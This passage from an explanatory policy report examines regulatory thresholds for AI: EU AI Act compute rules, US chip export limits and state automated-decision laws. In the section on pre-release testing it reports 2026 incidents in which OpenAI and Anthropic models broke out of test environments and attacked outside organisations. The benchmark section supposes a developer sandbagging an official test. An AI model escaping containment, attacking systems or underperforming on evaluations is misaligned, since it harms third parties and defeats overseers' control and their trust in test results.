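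This test does not depend on how much weight the tool carries. A recruiter who meets all three conditions could follow the software nine times out of ten, and the tool would still fall outside the definition. If the recruiter just clicks "approve", the tool is covered, however little weight the company's policy gives it. The table applies each test to the bank's score at 49 per cent, assuming that a trained recruiter actually reviews every applicant.

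| Test | Is the bank's tool covered? | Main duty if it is |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, final rule | No, on a literal reading | Annual bias audit |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (repealed) | Yes | Annual impact assessment |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Yes, if the score affects outcomes | Disclosures and records |
| California, November 2024 draft | Probably | Risk assessment |
| California, final text | No | Risk assessment |

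The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the final wording seemed to let people opt out only of automated decisions that fully replace human judgement. A business outside the definition may still owe a risk assessment for another reason, such as selling personal data. One commenter feared that, because the CPPA had deleted the term "artificial intelligence", companies would claim that their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA rejected this reading, answering that the definition includes any technology that replaces human judgement.

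As with the GDPR's criteria, the business first applies California's test to itself. But human involvement can leave records that an investigator could check. A recruiter who approved 400 rankings in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each applicant, hardly enough time to read a CV. An investigator could also count how often the recruiter departed from the software's ranking, although a recruiter who never did might have agreed with it each time.

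## The EU AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models

For the largest AI models, the EU uses a measure that a developer can calculate before it starts training, whereas New York and California base their tests on how an employer uses a tool's output, which outsiders can seldom see. These models can write, translate and program, so no list of uses would separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The AI Act instead uses cumulative training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that is specific to the most advanced models.

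The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

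### A presumption that providers can rebut

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies this test. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

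The guidelines expect a developer to estimate its compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before training starts. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. A developer with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its total compute and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or looks certain to.

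When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results well below those of the leading models. Planned safeguards don't support the argument, just as they don't exempt a company from a data protection assessment. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. If the facts change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

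The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

This leaves a gap for capable models trained with little compute. On the wording of Article 51, a model as capable as the most advanced ones has systemic risk whatever its training compute. But its provider doesn't have to notify anyone, because at present only two events require notice: passing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could close the gap by setting benchmarks, but an internal note from early 2026 listed the criteria for systemic risk among the work to postpone,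 according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The guidelines offer two formulas and let providers use other methods. The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

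Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was about this size.

The second formula works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the average share of that speed they achieve. Suppose the developer trains the same model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 66 days. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that on average. The result is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

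The first formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, but the training actually took about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

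Every operation counts equally toward the threshold, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that switches to faster, less precise arithmetic saves time and electricity but does not reduce its total.

### What goes into the total

As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then make several exceptions.

| Computation | Does it count? | Reason |
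|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | It changes the model's parameters directly |
| Generating private synthetic data (text written by a model) | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer needed all the samples to select the best |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | That work contributes to the new model's capabilities |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | It may look the same as any other public text |
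| Training the teacher used in distillation | No | The guidelines give none |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No | The guidelines give none |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | They don't improve the model |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only the researchers learn from them |

The rule on discarded samples prevents an obvious way of understating training compute. If a developer generates 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. Under the exception for public data, however, a developer can exclude the computation used to generate its synthetic data by publishing the data, though this also gives the data to its competitors.

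### A student below the line

In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model above as the teacher for a 70-billion-parameter student that is cheaper to run for everyday use. The student trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which the teacher generated 2 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per teacher parameter, because the teacher isn't being trained.

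| Item | FLOP | Does it count towards the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher writes 2 trillion private tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Student's official total | 7.9 × 10^24 | |
| Total including the teacher's training | 4.4 × 10^25 | |

The student is below the threshold even though producing it took more than four times that much compute. However, the guidelines exempt only the teacher's training. In some forms of distillation, the teacher also processes the entire training text and the student imitates its predictions. For 15 trillion tokens, that processing would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. On a natural reading, this compute counts towards the student's total, which rises to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

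It is also uncertain whether the student counts as a separate model. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends, so they define "model" broadly. The Commission could argue that a student is a further development of the same company's teacher. The company could answer that the student had its own large training run, which is where the guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins. The company's argument would be stronger if the teacher belonged to someone else.

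If the company releases the teacher in the EU, it must assess that model anyway, and much of the assessment will apply to the student. The exception matters more when the teacher stays inside the company, because the student may then be the only one of the two on the market.

### A margin of 30 per cent

Compute estimates are never exact, especially before training is complete. The guidelines accept an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a developer estimates 9.5 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere between about 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.24 × 10^25. A model reported as below the threshold could therefore exceed it by almost a quarter.

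The margin allows for genuine uncertainty in the estimate but doesn't change the 10^25 threshold. A developer whose best calculation gives 1.2 × 10^25 cannot report 9.5 × 10^24 just because that figure is within the margin. The developer must record its method, its assumptions and how uncertain they are. If better records later show that the total passed the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

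A small change in the assumed speed of the chips can decide whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations. If 5,000 H100 chips run for 60 days at 35 per cent of their peak speed, the total is 9.0 × 10^24, but at 45 per cent it is 1.2 × 10^25. A cloud provider's bill would show the number of chips and the hours, but an inspector would need the developer's own technical logs to check the percentage.

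### Later training and modified models

A developer might try to avoid the threshold by training a model to just below it, releasing the model, and adding more training later. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and all later training by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts toward the same model's total. If the first stage takes 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations and reinforcement learning after release takes 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. This is stricter than the EU's environmental rule, which measures a farm's extension on its own.

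The rule may be open to challenge in court. The Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after deployment does not count.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model. The Commission says in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will stay below the limit.

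The guidelines make the limit relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. But for a very large model, such as one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the one-third limit is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to improve that model without becoming its provider, while a company that used the same amount to train a new model would have to notify the Commission.

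Successive modifications are a bigger problem. In this example, three unrelated companies each add 30 per cent to the model they receive.

| Stage | Compute added | Cumulative total | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 8.0 × 10^24 | |
| First company | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | No |
| Second company | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 | No |
| Third company | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.76 × 10^25 | No |

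Together they have more than doubled the original compute and passed 10^25, yet none of them has reached the one-third limit. The first provider isn't responsible for the later work, because no one did it on that provider's behalf. The guidelines contain no explicit rule for adding such modifications together. It is also unclear from them whether the second company should compare its work with the first model or with the version it received. The second company's 3.1 × 10^24 would be 39 per cent of the first model's compute, which is over the limit.

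The Commission could still treat the third company as a provider if the combined result were much more capable, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could more easily add up several rounds of training by a single company, since these look like one modification in stages. But each modifier first decides for itself whether it is a provider, and it is most likely to check the one-third figure, under which it has no duties.

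### Compute as a proxy for capability

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, made a detailed case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argue that models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Training compute is also known early, and outsiders can partly check it using cloud companies' records. A threshold spares small developers because they can't afford training runs large enough to cross it. A developer that trains less to avoid a rule usually gets a weaker model. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter.

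The computer scientist Sara Hooker disagrees. *Beyond Training* summarises her position as being that the relationship between compute and risk changes, and that more compute doesn't always make a model more dangerous. Better data and methods let newer, smaller models outperform older, larger ones, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this.

A joint article by writers from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, and Google DeepMind divides the difficulty into three issues. The first is that some computation improves a model much more than the rest. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 77 per cent on a set of hard science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison is rough because it rests on a guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and because o1 also spent longer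 on each answer. By DeepSeek's figures, reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of its base model's compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent.

The usual totals also miss some of the compute developers use, and the article gives distillation, synthetic data and reward models as examples. The EU counts more of this compute than the 2023 US executive order, which left out synthetic data entirely, but it still excludes the training of teacher models and reward models. Counting a teacher's full training compute would create another problem, because a teacher may have dozens of student models and the full amount would be added to each one's total, even for a tiny model that corrects spelling.

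The article's last issue is that a model's abilities depend on more than its training compute. A coding model becomes much more useful with access to files, tools and the web, none of which adds to that compute. A model can also do better by working on a problem for longer or trying it many times. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses repeated attempts to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training.

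Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos treat the same weaknesses as legal loopholes. *Beyond Training* lists the four techniques they identify: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation for each answer. The EU's rules on merged weights and later training cover much of the first three, at least when one company does all the work. The threshold does not cover the fourth, because that computation happens after training.

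These objections weaken the threshold more as a measure of danger than as a filter. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers still expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and they see value in a figure that regulators can compare across companies. The filter works well for frontier companies, whose models are far above 10^25 FLOP by any count, but badly for small models that learn from stronger ones or reason at length, so the EU depends on designation to cover those.

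### More models above a fixed line

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 the group had identified more than 30. Later reports of Epoch's data disagree. The compliance website Tech Jack Solutions reported 12 "notable" models in April 2026, but its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 a month later. The two figures probably come from different lists. Any such count is partly guesswork because many companies no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it.

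In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would pass two compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Their 90 per cent range was 103 to 306 models above 10^25, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, the figure that several US states combine with a revenue test. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

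More models are crossing the threshold because it is fixed while training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years. Article 51 compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP is increasingly likely to be presumed dangerous even though it is far from the frontier. Its provider can rebut the presumption, but both the provider and the Commission then have to do the paperwork that a threshold is supposed to avoid.

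The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany have pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Erben and colleagues, who recommend a threshold of 10^26 and regular reviews. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed itself, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 that September.

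Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude many models that are no longer exceptional. It would also make the student in the earlier example much easier to build, because a company could use ten times as much compute before it had to notify anyone. The case for a higher threshold is therefore stronger if the Commission is willing to designate models below it. It isn't clear whether the Commission has designated any so far.

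### Threshold-hugging or efficiency

It is unclear whether any developer has deliberately kept a model below 10^25. Models below the line are common, but developers have strong commercial reasons to build them. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers say developers distill models because a smaller model answers faster and costs less to run, since it needs fewer chips. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers would do this even without the AI Act.

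DeepSeek-V3 performed strongly but was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the Act's threshold. The need to economize on compute explains this figure better than an attempt to avoid the EU rule does. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, and it released the model before the EU's duties began to apply. Three times as much compute would also still have been under the threshold.

The worked example of the notch suggests that the temptation to avoid the threshold is greatest for a developer whose preferred training run is slightly above 10^25 FLOP, perhaps 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^25. It could stop training a little early and lose very little quality, or keep the full run and assume a lower chip efficiency when estimating its compute. A company that needs 10^26 FLOP to compete with the leaders won't cut its training run by 90 per cent to avoid an assessment.

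The Commission could check whether models cluster just below the threshold by collecting training compute figures for every model between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Providers of most general-purpose models must record these figures and give them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. Even a few cases might be informative if planning documents showed that a developer had reduced a training run after estimating its compute. But open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this record-keeping, so some of the most relevant records may not exist.

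In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Benchmark scores and user reach

Studies for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, have proposed two other triggers. One is a model's score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The other is its reach, meaning how many people and businesses use it.

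A benchmark score would catch a capable distilled model that the compute threshold misses, because it measures performance regardless of how the model was trained. It is also closer to the legal test in Article 51. The main drawback, as with other capability tests, is that a developer can only forecast the score until the model exists. Benchmarks also age quickly, so a score that only the leading models reach this year may be reached by half the market next year.

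If a benchmark score were the trigger, a developer might be tempted to make its model do badly in the official test. Marketing limits this temptation somewhat, since a company can't easily advertise a score of 90 per cent and report 60 per cent to the Commission. But it could still run the official test with different settings, such as less time to answer. A benchmark trigger would therefore need rules on tools and answering time as detailed as the present rules on counting compute.

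A model's reach, or how widely it is used, affects its risk separately from its capability. A moderately capable model that runs in hospitals, banks and ministries across Europe could do more damage through an ordinary fault than a more capable model with few users. But reach becomes clear only after release, so it suits later designation better than an assessment before launch. The developer of a downloadable model may never know how many people use it.

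### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Compute can identify a model before training, but the duties take full effect only when the model reaches the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before then, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. A company might therefore accept that its model is far above 10^25 and still argue that it owes no assessment yet.

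Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this an active dispute. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January.

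Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but disagreed about escapes, saying it can act if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both comments.

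Scannell's argument about the word "market" is the more convincing one. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. As *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes, the Act also excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

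The Commission has a stronger argument based on risk assessment. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", which begins, according to the guidelines, with the large pre-training run. The guidelines call for thorough assessment before key decisions, and require notice before training ends if total training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Requiring notice so early would make little sense if every duty to assess began at release. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

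The Commission's questions fit this second approach. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they include whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The AI Act's scientific panel also contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model broke containment and what they had since changed in their risk assessments.

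This argument is easiest to make about a model that the company later releases, because the provider is then responsible for the model's whole lifecycle. A model that never leaves the company is harder to cover. The guidelines count a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. A company that runs its customer service on an unreleased model would probably be covered, but one that uses the same model only to design its successor could still call that research, even if the model took 10^26 FLOP to train and can break into other companies' computers.

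## US export limits on AI chips: products built to fit under a number

Under US export rules, a company needs a government licence to sell China an AI chip that exceeds certain technical limits, and for most of the time since 2022 officials have reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. The rules don't require anyone to assess a risk, but they are useful evidence about triggers. The limits and the chips' specifications are both public, so outsiders can see how quickly a hardware company responds to a limit. Outsiders can't see this for the EU's training-compute threshold, because many developers don't publish their compute figures.

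### Two limits joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The connection speed and the score are both based on the highest values in the maker's manual or brochure.

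The Bureau had reason to consider the connections between chips as well as the chips' speed. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave fast chips waiting for data.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned 26 per cent of its revenue in mainland China in its 2022 financial year (TechNode, 2022). Its A100 chip was just above the processing limit and exactly at the bandwidth limit. Nvidia produced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 GB/s (techyes, 2022), below the bandwidth limit. Nvidia later modified its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800.

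| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed (limit 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The rule joined its two tests with "and", so Nvidia could exempt a chip by getting it under either limit. Getting the H100 under the processing limit of 4,800 would have meant removing about 70 per cent of its arithmetic power, so slowing its links was a much smaller sacrifice. The choice is less obvious for the A100, which was only 4 per cent above the processing limit and would also have been exempt with slightly less processing power and full-speed links. Perhaps Nvidia preferred a single method that worked for both generations.

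Nvidia had to make the cut permanent because the rule also covered chips that customers could program to reach 600 GB/s. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed it. The company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

The Wall Street Journal, cited by techyes, expected the A800's slower links to make it significantly less effective in something like a supercomputer, but analysts quoted in Caixin's *Will Nvidia’s Custom-Made New Chip for China Work?* (2022) thought it would be good enough for most uses. Later events mostly support the analysts. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s after adapting its software to the slower links.

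### Density replaces bandwidth

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. The National Law Review notes that the bureau's revised rule, announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the bandwidth test. The rule kept the processing score, renamed "total processing performance", and a score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence. The revised rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

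The revision also added "performance density", which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistor designs. A data-centre chip came under the rule if it met any one of these tests:

- a score of at least 4,800, at any density;
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

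Exporters could send some of the less powerful chips on this list to China without an ordinary licence if they notified the Bureau and the government did not object within 25 days. Data-centre chips with a density of 5.92 or more did not qualify.

The Bureau added a density threshold to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company splits a design like the A100, which scores 4,992 and measures 826 square millimetres, into two chips that each score 2,496 and measure 413 square millimetres. A limit of 4,800 alone would exempt both chips, but each still has a density of about 6, so both remain covered. To bring the density below 1.6, the company would have to spread each chip over more than 1,560 square millimetres. The pair would then need almost four times as much silicon as the original.

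Density works here as a partial aggregation rule built into the product description. But chips that score below 1,600 are exempt at any density, so a buyer could still match one H100 with ten of them. This kind of splitting is expensive because each chip would need its own memory and connections.

The revised rule exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" up to a score of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300. At the end of 2023 the company introduced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored about 4,700.

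### The H20 and the property nobody had limited

Within weeks of the revision, reports described three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The table uses their reported specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Density | Limit it stays just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

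Each chip is within 4 per cent of a different limit. Three products are far too few to measure bunching, but there is little need to measure it, since Nvidia had openly designed its earlier China chips to meet the rules. Nvidia apparently wanted to avoid even the lighter requirement to notify the government and wait 25 days for a possible refusal, since the chips also stay below the level that would have triggered it.

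Nvidia cut back the H20 far more than it had the A800. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic power, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But the new rule did not limit memory, and it no longer limited the links between chips. The H20 has 96 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB, reads it at 4.0 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s, and keeps the full 900 GB/s links.

Memory speed matters most when a trained model is generating text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, the H20 can read them all about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could generate text for a single user roughly a fifth faster. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, and arithmetic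 speed becomes the bottleneck.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds, so Nvidia reduced link speed to stay below one of them. The 2023 rule made meeting any one threshold enough, so a new chip had to stay below all of them. Nvidia complied by reducing arithmetic speed, but kept memory speed, which the rule didn't measure. This mattered more as models began to spend longer reasoning about each answer, which made chips that are good at running models more valuable.

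### Weeks to redesign, months to regulate

| Step | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Government letters restrict the A100 and H100 | Late August 2022 | |
| First rule | 7 October 2022 | About six weeks after the letters |
| A800 becomes public | Early November 2022 | One month after the rule |
| H800 becomes public | March 2023 | Over five months after the rule |
| Rule revised to cover both | October 2023 | 11 months after the A800, seven after the H800 |
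| Reports of the H20, L20 and L2 | November 2023 | About three weeks after the revision |
| Government requires a licence for the H20 | April 2025 | 17 months after the reports |

The one-month figure for the A800 slightly overstates how quickly Nvidia responded. The letters of August 2022 had already restricted future chips that matched the A100 in both processing and links, so the company knew roughly where the limits would be. Nvidia said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. The H20 also took longer to reach customers than the table suggests. TweakTown reported that its launch, planned for 16 November 2023, slipped by months.

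Nvidia moved much faster than the Bureau because it could adapt existing designs by disabling parts of them, whereas a new chip takes years. The Bureau had to find out what the modified chips could do, consult its technical advisers and answer comments on 78 topics. It did save time by putting the 2022 rule into force without a long notice period, explaining that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

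### Designing to the limit as compliance

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, criticised companies that redesign a chip around a "particular cut line" so that it can still be used for AI. "I'm going to control it the very next day," she said, according to Fortune (2023). But the A800 was on sale for most of a year before export limits covered it, and the H20 for longer.

The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* defends the manufacturers. It argues that by publishing a limit, the government indicates that chips below it are acceptable for export, and that officials who object to those chips have set the limit in the wrong place.

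This defence of Nvidia's conduct is hard to rebut. The government asked for weaker chips, and Nvidia made them, announced them and did not disguise their specifications. That is quite different from the official who writes a low estimate for an unchanged purchase. A rule that exempts fast chips with slow links gives companies a reason to build them.

The A800 and the H20 both complied with the US export limits, but compliance alone doesn't show whether the limits achieved their purpose. The A800 kept nearly all of the ability that worried the Bureau of Industry and Security, while the H20 lost most of its value for training.

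Raimondo's threat also had a drawback. If officials may ban any chip that comes too close to the published limit, only they know the real limit, which is lower. A cautious company would leave a wide margin, which might suit the government, but the company could no longer tell from the published number whether a product that took months to prepare would be legal to sell.

### From the H20 to the H200

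On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not covered these properties. Nvidia again responded with a chip that fell just under a limit. News reports that August said the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, while the April restrictions included a limit of 1,400 GB/s.

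The US government reversed course in July 2025 and said it would grant licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. The rules formally changed in January 2026, when the government began considering H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The arrangement also put a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States en route to China.

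The H200's score is more than three times the limit of 4,800, and it still needs a licence. Once the government became willing to license a full-strength chip, Nvidia had much less reason to build another weak one, even though the limit had not changed.

*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), congressional records show licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to export. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive,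 Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Adding up rented chips

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing any chips. A commenter raised this problem after the 2022 rule, and the Bureau said in October 2023 that it shared the concern. In November 2026 it issued a rule intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

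The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The rule counts chips together across "linked data centers", which are sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources and workloads. If an operator provides 700 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites, each site is below the threshold on its own, but if the sites are linked, their total is about 22 million and the rule applies.

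The law firm is already advising operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count their sites as one, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer might also try renting 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators. That would work poorly for training one large model, since the chips would have to exchange results between distant sites. It would work much better for running finished models, because each site can answer users' questions without the others.

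## California, New York and Illinois: a compute test plus a revenue test

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks if they meet two tests. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Like the first US export rule on chips, the laws apply only when both tests are met, so a developer can avoid the assessment by staying under either threshold. Over two years of bargaining, the revenue test replaced an earlier test based on what a model cost to train.

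### From training cost to revenue

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, with outside auditors checking their work. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the next year's bill, describes these requirements.

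As chips became cheaper, the dollar figure in SB 1047 would have raised the effective compute threshold without a vote. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At $2 an hour that costs $140 million, so the bill would have covered the model, but at $1.40 an hour it costs $98 million and the model would have been exempt.

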